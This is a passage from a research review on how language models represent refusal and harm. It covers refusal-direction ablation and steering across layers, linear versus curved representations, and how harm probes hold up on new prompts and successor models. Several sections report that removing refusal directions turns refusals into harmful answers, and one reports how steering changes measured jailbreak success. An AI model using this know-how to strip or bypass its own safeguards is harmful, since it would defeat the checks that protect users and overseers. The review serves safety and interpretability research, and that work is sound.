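Later layers may restore what an early ablation removes. When Foo and Lee removed the directions of layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. But removing layer 15's direction alone has a large effect, so this result does not show whether later layers restore what was removed. The early ablation may also miss some information about harm. It covered every token, but its direction came from the last token, and information about harm at the words of the request may lie along other directions, as in the toy case.

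The harmless prompts came from templates, which probably made the two groups easier to separate and the effects larger. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79 but was still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

The tested directions had small effects at the projector, but the model does use the audio, since silencing the audio encoder's output changed the margin by −4.7. The information that makes a spoken request harmful has to pass through the projector, so the small effects show only that these directions do not capture it there. The language model may first have to combine the sounds into a meaning. At layer 16, a direction computed from written prompts had 99% as much effect on spoken prompts as the direction computed from speech, which suggests that the audio model inherits much of its refusal mechanism from the text model.

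In the four other audio models, the largest effects also occurred inside the language model. But a lower margin did not always lead to harmful answers. The table covers the four models that Foo and Lee tested on new kinds of harm.

| Model | Margin before | Change | Sum | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
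| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

The sums are rough because the first two columns come from separate runs, but they suggest that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started so far on the side of refusal that a similar shift left them there.

### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Studies of other concepts also find that probes and steering can work best at different depths. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three multimodal models. The best layer for a probe ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, and the best layer for steering ranged from 48% to 74%. The paper proposes that steering works where the concept is already readable and enough layers remain to process the change. This rule failed for one model, whose best steering layer was nine layers later than predicted.

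Steering sometimes helps more at the layers where probes are more accurate. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was close to zero for a speaker's sex in one model, but 0.64 for age in another. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of an edit at the best layer for probing disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of edits across a range of layers lasted to the output.

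In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared two ways of choosing layers for refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They compared separation, which is the length of the difference in mean activations divided by the average activation length, with causal effect, measured by patching activations between harmful and harmless prompts. The causal effect peaked in late layers, often after separation had started to decline.

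Steering worked better at layers chosen by separation than at layers chosen by patching effect. In one version of Gemma, adding a refusal vector at the five layers with the greatest separation cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 at the five layers with the greatest patching effect. In one version of Qwen, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

How well a direction separates groups of prompts does not measure its causal effect, but the results of causal tests also depend on the layer tested. Patching whole activations favours late layers because the model computes the next word from the final token's last-layer activation alone, so a patch that covers that token must have its full effect there. Steering in a late layer leaves few later layers for the edit to affect, and because activations grow with depth, a vector of fixed length is also a smaller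 relative change.

The layers at which removing a direction has an effect can also differ between kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied two directions in Gemma-2-9B, one tied to refusals of harmful content and the other to deflections of questions about the model itself. Removing the deflection direction had an effect from layer 9 onwards, while removing the harmful-content direction had almost none until layer 20. At layer 31, removing the harmful-content direction also affected replies to questions about the model. How independent the two directions appear therefore depends on the layer.

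### How the choice of layer can flatter a linear account

Testing many layers and reporting the best one can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a researcher tests 160 directions on 64 prompts each, and the true refusal rate is 50% whichever direction is removed. Each measured rate would typically be off by about 6 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best direction would appear to reduce refusal by about 17 points more than it really does. The actual bias is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results. Arditi and colleagues avoided this bias by testing their chosen direction on new requests.

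Even if a direction works on new requests at the best of 32 layers, refusal may still be nonlinear, or spread over several directions, at other layers. Choosing a layer only by how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts is also risky. Maskey and colleagues took their direction from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B because the separation was cleanest there, and it did reduce refusal. But near-perfect separation does not guarantee this, as layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni shows.

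The choice of layer can even reverse a conclusion about whether removing harmful content reduces refusal. In Reblitz-Richardson's interchange test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content at layers 8, 12 and 14 moved the model away from refusal. At layer 16, removing it had no clear effect, although adding it still moved the model towards refusal. Refusal looked irreversible at layer 16 because the test came after the model had largely settled its answer.

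The effect also depends on the form of the edit. Removing the refusal direction from one layer's output made OLMo-3 refuse more often, but editing the weights so that a layer could not write along its refusal direction cut refusal from 57.5% to zero. In Llama, the same kind of weight edit reduced refusal only from 90% to 47.5%.

### A narrow channel just before the reply

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how many dimensions the activations use at different tokens. The measure is the participation ratio:

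PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their d perpendicular principal directions. If the activations vary equally along n directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is n. If the variances are 9, 1 and 1, the ratio is 121/83, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is along one direction.

| Model | Decision token | Last content token | Average of content tokens |
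|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | not given | not given |

Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal direction at the decision token, a template token just before the reply. The paper's main text reports values above 33 for the content tokens in the first three models, but its appendix gives the slightly lower averages shown here for Qwen and Llama. The figure for GPT-OSS comes from rescaled activations and is 9.4 without rescaling.

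The bottleneck may have little to do with refusal. The decision token is the same in every prompt, so its activations differ only through what attention brings in from earlier tokens. Activations at content tokens also differ because the words themselves vary between prompts.

A low cosine is weaker evidence of separation in a narrow channel, because random vectors have larger cosines when fewer dimensions are in use. Their typical cosine is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions but about 0.26 in 14.7 equally used ones. In OLMo-3, the refusal and judgment directions at the decision token have a cosine of 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this low value as active separation, noting that random directions with the same pattern of variance can reach 0.41. But about three in ten random pairs in a 15-dimensional space would have a cosine at least as close to zero, so the value is not evidence that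 the model actively separates refusal from judgment, though it gives no sign that they are linked either.

Measuring how much of a direction lies in the three-dimensional moral subspace fails at the decision token for a similar reason. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions would have a component in that subspace about √(3/14.7), or 45%, as long as the direction itself. Reblitz-Richardson tested the method on directions known to be moral, leaving each out of the subspace before measuring it. The results were 40% to 47%, no better than chance. A low result for refusal at this token therefore could not show that refusal lacks moral content.

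Directions from different tokens are harder to compare because activations at those tokens vary along different dimensions. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, but the difference in tokens makes this weaker evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct. The results of their reply inversion task are better evidence because they don't depend on the angle between the directions.

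### What pretraining provides

Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of OLMo-3, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow the model's directions through training. The moral subspace formed early: after 1,000 steps of pretraining, its cosine with the version at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, reducing its cosine with the pretrained version to 0.757, and later training hardly moved it.

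Fine-tuning turned the subspace further than the rest of pretraining had, since pretraining turned it only about 30 degrees (a cosine of 0.869). A linear probe for moral content still scored 100% at every checkpoint, so a concept can stay perfectly readable while its direction changes a lot.

Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model and compared it with the refusal direction of the finished chat model. The cosine was 0.155, about twice the upper range for random directions with a similar pattern of variance (0.070), so the pretrained model has at most a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, this precursor settled into a stable form but got no closer to the refusal direction, with a cosine that stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts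 agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low cosines.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds refusal largely from scratch, while moral understanding comes from pretraining. The paper contrasts 0.155 for the refusal direction with 0.999 for the moral subspace, which overstates the difference because 0.999 describes change within pretraining. The matching figure for change after pretraining is 0.757. The moral subspace also comes from ordinary words, whereas the refusal direction comes from a chat-template token that may mean little to a pretrained model. Some of the change in the refusal direction could therefore reflect the model learning what that token is for. Measuring the judgment direction at the same token throughout training would help separate the two explanations.

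*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was highly similar before and after post-training and worked in both versions of a model. The refusal direction changed, and the one from the base model had limited effect in the post-trained model. In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base model but found one after supervised fine-tuning. The direction stayed closely aligned with the final one from then on, but removing it reduced refusal much more in the later versions.

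### Whether training concentrates or spreads refusal

Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning that added written reasoning before the decision to answer or refuse, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In all three models they tested, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning.

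In Llama and Qwen, separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked and then fell across the layers after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually after training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning spreads the refusal signal across layers. Reasoning may instead move the signal to later tokens, since a model that reasons first need not decide whether to refuse before its reply begins. The versions also behaved very differently. Gemma refused 36.0% of harmless but alarming prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.8% after training with reasoning and 31.6% after ORPO. A direction computed from the same prompts in each version would reflect this difference in behaviour as well as any difference in mechanism. ORPO also used a smaller dataset. Every run used the same random seed, so the study does not show how much results vary between runs of the same method.

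Models that behave similarly can still differ. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model, each trained on different data at the end of pretraining. They refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, then diverged under the same preference training. The paper compared only their behaviour, so it does not show whether their refusal directions differed before preference training.

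Labunets also works out why repeated openings would concentrate refusal along one line. To make a refusal's first token r more likely, a training step pushes the final activation in the direction

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … )

where each w is the output vector for a token and each p is its current probability. The term w_r is the same in every example if all refusals share a first token. The stable rank of the table of target tokens is 1 divided by the share of the commonest one. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. Labunets calculated these pushes in OLMo 2 1B without changing its weights. More varied openings raised their stable rank in the middle layers as well as the last one, which supports the earlier finding that varied openings weaken the removal of a single direction.

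Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, spread refusal deliberately. They repeated three steps ten times:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it, along with all the directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with those directions missing.

Removing all ten directions from the resulting version of Llama 3 8B raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round of training removed only the newest direction, removing all ten raised harmful answers to 97%, even though several of them could cause refusal when added. Several directions can therefore each cause refusal without being independent backups. The number of directions a model needs for refusal also depends on its training, so the single direction in ordinary chat models is not a necessary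 feature of refusal.

The last five of the ten directions barely appeared in the main model's activations on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may have learned in later rounds to refuse by nonlinear means. But the final round trained it to refuse with all ten directions missing, so it had to use some other means, which could just as well be an eleventh direction.

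## Direct measurements of curved and nonlinear structure

Suggestions that a model refuses by nonlinear means, like Coalson and Hong's, are hard to assess partly because "nonlinear" can mean quite different things:

- Several straight dimensions. Activations differ along more than one direction, but the differences still combine by addition.
- A curved surface. Activations lie along a curve or a bent sheet, so a straight line between two of them passes through places where no real activation lies.
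- A threshold. The concept has a straight coordinate, but later layers respond to it unevenly, for example by refusing only above a certain value.

### Telling the three apart

Suppose every activation has the form m + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where m is a constant and d₁ and d₂ are directions. No single direction describes these activations, but two linear probes can recover z₁ and z₂, and adding a vector can change either one. This structure is still linear in the subspace sense, and so are the refusal cones that optimisation finds. The constant m, which matters in Marshall and colleagues' affine account, shifts the plane away from the origin but keeps it flat.

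A threshold is also compatible with a linear representation, so an S-shaped steering curve is not evidence of curvature. Suppose each addition of a refusal vector raises the log-odds of refusal by 2, from −4 to 4. The probability of refusal then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. It rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, even though the log-odds rise in a straight line.

Curvature is easy to miss. Suppose harmless requests lie at (1, 0), borderline ones at (0, 1) and severely harmful ones at (−1, 0), along a semicircle. A probe that reads only the first coordinate ranks all three correctly, and subtracting the harmless mean from the severe mean gives the vector (−2, 0). But the midpoint between those two means is (0, 0), far from the borderline requests. Most refusal experiments cannot detect such a curve because they compare only one harmful average with one harmless average,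 and any two points lie on a straight line.

### Days on a circle and positions stored by size

The best-known curved representation is the circle of weekdays. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar sparse-autoencoder features and found groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that place the days of the week and the months around a circle in calendar order. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". For day number d, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the point

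(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Engels and colleagues replaced the day's point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The models therefore use the circle, and no single direction can replace it, because the day is represented by an angle. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is still linear in the subspace sense, since it lies in a plane.

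It is less clear that the model uses the curve between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation slightly towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that clock times in Llama-3.1-8B moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Shifting the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an edit of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

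Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring. When they moved the activation around the ring at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, the same movement changed the output much more smoothly. Whether an experiment detects a threshold, including one for refusal, can therefore depend on how many layers remain after the edit. Weekdays are discrete, though, so a concept that comes in degrees, such as harm, may behave differently.

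Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running state, can depart further from linear directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol at a different scale, much as the number 472 holds three digits as a single point on a line. Reading the 7 requires first subtracting 400, and no formula of the form a × number + b gives the middle digit of every three-digit number.

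The researchers tried to change stored symbols with two kinds of edit. Linear edits swap a subspace for each position or each pair of neighbouring symbols. "Onion" edits add a symbol's vector, scaled for the symbol's position. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of the network's state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
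| Linear edit, single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear edit, pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Linear and onion edits both work in the largest networks, so finding that one kind of edit works does not rule out the other description.

The strong hypothesis covers all features, so these exceptions refute it, but we can't infer from them alone whether refusal is linear. Days of the week repeat in a cycle, which harm does not, and the smallest recurrent networks had only 48 to 64 dimensions for up to nine symbols. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for dates and spirals for numbers, but it lists refusal only once, under linear representations.

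### Pictures of harmful and harmless prompts

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that refusal is nonlinear, in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six small models from three families and reduced the activations at the last token to a few dimensions by three methods. One was principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variation. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours.

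The separation score is the average distance within the groups minus the average distance between them, after scaling each dimension of the result. A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means they are very well separated. The table gives the best score for each model, with its layer in brackets.

| Model | Layers | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.45 (12) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
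| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.51 (24) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | −0.46 (1) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | −0.44 (4) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom-560M | 24 | −0.41 (5) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom-3B | 30 | −0.40 (6) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

The nonlinear methods separated the groups better in every model, and Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. But data with no curved structure can produce the same improvement. Suppose harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1) in equal numbers, and harmless ones at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, yet the score is only −0.5, because the second coordinate spreads out each group. If a method maps all the harmful prompts to one point and all the harmless ones to another, the score becomes −1. The score improves because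 the method removes the spread within each group.

t-SNE and UMAP preserve neighbourhoods but largely not long distances, so they can draw a straight strand of points as a curl, break it into clumps or widen the gap between two groups. The smaller clusters that Hildebrandt and colleagues saw among harmful prompts are also weak evidence of curvature, since they would appear even if each kind of harm had its own straight direction.

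The paper also reports that Qwen models separated the prompts in early layers, Bloom models in early to middle layers, and Llama models gradually, with the clearest separation deeper in the network. This order matches the PCA column, but with UMAP, the best layer was 18 for Qwen2-1.5B and near the end for both Bloom models. The labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refused them. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not test a classifier on new prompts or edit the activations.

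### The distortion ratio

A better measure of curvature compares two distances between the same points:

distortion ratio = shortest path along the data surface ÷ straight-line distance

The ratio of the path length along a surface to the straight-line distance is 1 on a flat surface with no gaps. On a curved surface, it depends on how far apart the chosen points are. On a circle of radius 1, the ratio is 1.57 for opposite ends of a semicircle, where the path is π and the straight line is 2, and 1.11 for points a quarter of a circle apart.

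Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, estimated this ratio for activations related to self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility, which is the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Activations are scattered points, so the researchers first had to estimate a surface. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation x into a short code z and decode it again. The decoder's Jacobian J gives the distance that the decoded activation moves for a small step in z:

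length of a small step dz = √(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz)

Raval and colleagues searched for the shortest path between two codes, added up the lengths of its steps, and repeated this for 500 random pairs of activations per concept. Many ratios were far above 1, and they varied by concept. The researchers conclude that the activations do not have a linear geometry.

The measurement does not support that conclusion, because the two distances use different units. The paper measures path length in units of activation, but measures straight-line distance between the codes, as |z₁ − z₂|. If the activations lay on a straight line and the decoder were x = 3z, every path would be three times as long as the distance between its codes, so the ratio would be 3 with no curvature. Training pushes the codes towards a standard spread whatever the spread of the activations, so concepts with more widely spread activations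 could get higher ratios. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which tend to have few examples, so an empty gap between two groups could raise the ratio. On simulated spheres the ratio rose with curvature, but this does not show how much of the ratio in a language model comes from scale or gaps. Measuring both distances between decoded activations would fix the mismatch in units.

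### Steering along a curve

Raval and colleagues also tested whether a curved edit works better than a straight one. Their method, Curveball steering, relies on the fact that adding products of an activation's entries as new coordinates can make a curve straight. For an activation (p, q), these products include p², q² and pq. The circle p² + q² = 1, for example, has the equation of a straight line in the coordinates p² and q².

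A large activation has too many such products to list. The polynomial kernel k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ⁿ, with n equal to 2 or 3, gives the dot product of two expanded activations directly. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the kernel to give every training activation 20 coordinates in the expanded space.
2. Subtract the mean for examples without the trait from the mean for examples with it.
3. For each new token, convert the activation to these coordinates, add a multiple of the difference, and convert back approximately.
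4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the 20 coordinates failed to reproduce.

Steering needs a map that can be applied to new activations and reversed. Raval and colleagues rejected t-SNE and UMAP because these methods place a fixed set of points and must be rerun to add a new one.

They compared the method with a difference-in-means vector in two small models. The first four rows of the table give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour. The other rows give the increase in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned.

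| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
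| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

Curveball steering did better than linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. Its advantage was mostly in the multiple-choice behaviours. Raval and colleagues tested power-seeking and corrigibility, which matter for safety, but not refusal or harmfulness.

In Phi, the linear vector moved each of the four behaviours by less than 3 points, so Curveball's large gains there may reflect a poor baseline. A different layer or extraction method might have improved the vector. The simulation that links Curveball's advantage to curvature also confounds curvature with size. It placed two groups on a sphere of radius 10/κ, where κ is the curvature, and linear steering became much worse above κ = 8. The sphere shrinks as κ rises, so a straight step of the same length overshoots it further.

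Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to their edit adapting to each activation's position. In three of the four behaviours, activations further from their targets received larger steps, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. But the affine edit, which is straight, also moves distant activations further, because it resets the component along one direction to a chosen value. Comparing Curveball steering with the affine edit would help show whether the curve itself matters.

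For refusal, the closest experiment is in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), which trained rotations of the activations instead of a vector to add. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rotation controlled refusal even though the edited activations ended up far from the usual refusal direction. The paper does not present this as proof that the geometry of refusal goes beyond one direction. Proving that would require forcing the rotation towards the refusal direction and measuring how much control is lost. A rotation is also a linear map, even though it moves an activation along an arc.

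### Linear and nonlinear probes on new prompts

If harmfulness lay on a strongly curved surface, one might expect nonlinear probes to detect it much better than linear ones. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, compared them on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens to get a vector z, then trained a polynomial probe:

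score = w₀ + w·z + quadratic terms + … + fifth-order terms

Without the higher-order terms, this is a linear probe. The researchers trained on part of a set of about 87,000 prompts, used the rest for validation, and tested on a separate set of about 1,700. The table gives F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, on a scale of 0 to 100.

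| Model | Linear, test | Polynomial, test | Gain on test | Gain on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 30B base | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

Nonlinear probes gain little over linear ones. In Qwen, most of the gain on validation prompts disappeared on the test set, where the three other nonlinear probes did slightly worse than the linear one. Every linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on validation, so the change of prompts affected scores far more than the shape of the boundary did. Oldfield and colleagues report gains of up to 10% on particular categories of harm, so a nonlinear boundary may help more with some kinds of request than with others.

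Even if a nonlinear probe greatly outperformed a linear one, this would not show that the features are curved. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, which measure violence and fraud. Harmful prompts lie at (3, 0) and (0, 3), and harmless ones lie at (0, 0) and (2, 2). No single linear probe can separate them, but two together can by flagging a prompt when either entry exceeds 2.5. Each feature still lies along a straight direction, and only the rule that combines them is nonlinear. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes detectors of this kind, which flag a token if any of several probes fires. Training models against single linear probes, groups of probes and nonlinear versions gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability.

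Differences in how probes combine tokens can also look like an effect of nonlinearity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe averaged over all tokens had a weighted error of 6.18%, compared with about 2.5% for their best nonlinear probes, and it missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Using the highest running average of the linear token scores instead reduced those misses to under 2%, but false alarms rose so much that the overall error increased to 8.63%. The linear scores could therefore detect the long attacks, which the first probe missed because averaging over all tokens diluted the signal.

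### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would start with requests that vary in severity but are as similar as possible in topic and wording, because wording partly affects the output of harm probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, on an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of their advantage over a classifier that used only the prompts' words. Borderline requests matter most, since a curve and a straight line can share both endpoints and differ only in the middle.

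Researchers could fit a curve and a flat subspace to the activations of requests about some kinds of harm, then compare how well each predicts the activations of borderline requests about other kinds. The curve and the subspace should be similarly flexible, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can fit almost anything. The subspace should also have enough dimensions to contain the curve, as a plane contains the circle formed by representations of the weekdays. Running the same comparison on simulated flat data with the same spread as the real activations would show how often the method finds curvature by mistake.

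Researchers would then need to intervene on the activations. In a layer early enough for the rest of the network to respond, they could move a harmless request's activation to the middle of the curve or to the middle of the straight line, then compare the log-odds of refusal with those for real borderline requests. If only the point on the curve reproduced the model's behaviour on real borderline requests, that would be good evidence that the model uses a curved representation. If both points did, the straight line would be enough for controlling refusal, even if the activations themselves lay on a curve. None of these studies has run such a test for refusal or harmfulness.

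## Testing harm probes on new prompts and new models

The results on WildGuardMix suggest that changing the prompts can affect a harm probe's score far more than changing the shape of its boundary. A probe is useful as a harm detector only if it still works on prompts unlike its training examples. Developers keep replacing their models, so it also matters whether a probe fitted to one model works on the next.

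### Near-perfect scores on familiar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last layer's activation at the last token. When they trained and tested on prompts from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested on datasets not used in training: harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and everyday instructions from Dolly. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly in four of the 14 cases.

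| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Wang and colleagues report accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points. Across all 14 cases, accuracy fell 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections but only 4 to 21 on Dolly, so the probes failed mostly by misclassifying harmful requests as harmless.

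These figures do not measure how well the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Each new collection contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of its prompts that score above a fixed threshold. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. The AUC could be anywhere from 0, if every HarmBench prompt scored below all of Dolly, to about 0.90, if every HarmBench prompt scored just below the threshold and above the unflagged Dolly prompts.

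### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. They first compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. On familiar data, the classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. These scores are a reason to distrust the benchmark, because they show that wording alone is usually enough to label its prompts correctly. But they are weak evidence that the probes learned surface patterns, since a probe that detects harmfulness would also score close to 100% on such prompts.

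The controlled experiments are more informative. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased these versions, the probes flagged 0% to 17% of them. In a separate test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

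A model can represent harm along a single direction and still produce these results. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for harmful content and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 for the blunt phrasing typical of harmful datasets and 0 otherwise. The harmful training prompts lie at (1, 3) and the harmless ones at (0, 0). Using the difference in means, (1, 3), as the probe's weights gives them scores of 10 and 0, with a midway threshold of 5. The probe then flags a harmless request in blunt phrasing, at (0, 3), which scores 9, and misses a harmful request in ordinary phrasing, at (1, 0), which scores 1. The weights (1, 0) would classify all four cases correctly, but they separate the training prompts no better than (1, 3) does.

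The paraphrasing experiment needs one more control, because a probe that labelled all unfamiliar text harmless would also do well on rephrased harmless prompts. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes still detect harmful content when the phrasing changes.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were correct for 96.5% to 100% of each dataset. This does not prove that the information was already there for a probe to read, because a question about safety may make the model compute something that it would not otherwise compute at that token.

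### From a base model to its successors

The 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest use the same alarming words, so vocabulary is a much poorer guide to which are harmful. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) trained linear probes on XSTest in four base models. Each test held out from training a whole type of prompt, such as figurative language, and its unsafe counterparts.

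Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on examples curated with R1, its larger reasoning model. The table shows how far the safety direction, defined here as the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts, rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Chat: rotation | Chat: AUC change |
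|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The intervals around these changes include losses of up to about 0.045. On independent prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

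Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these directions by comparable amounts, so the rotation is not specific to safety.

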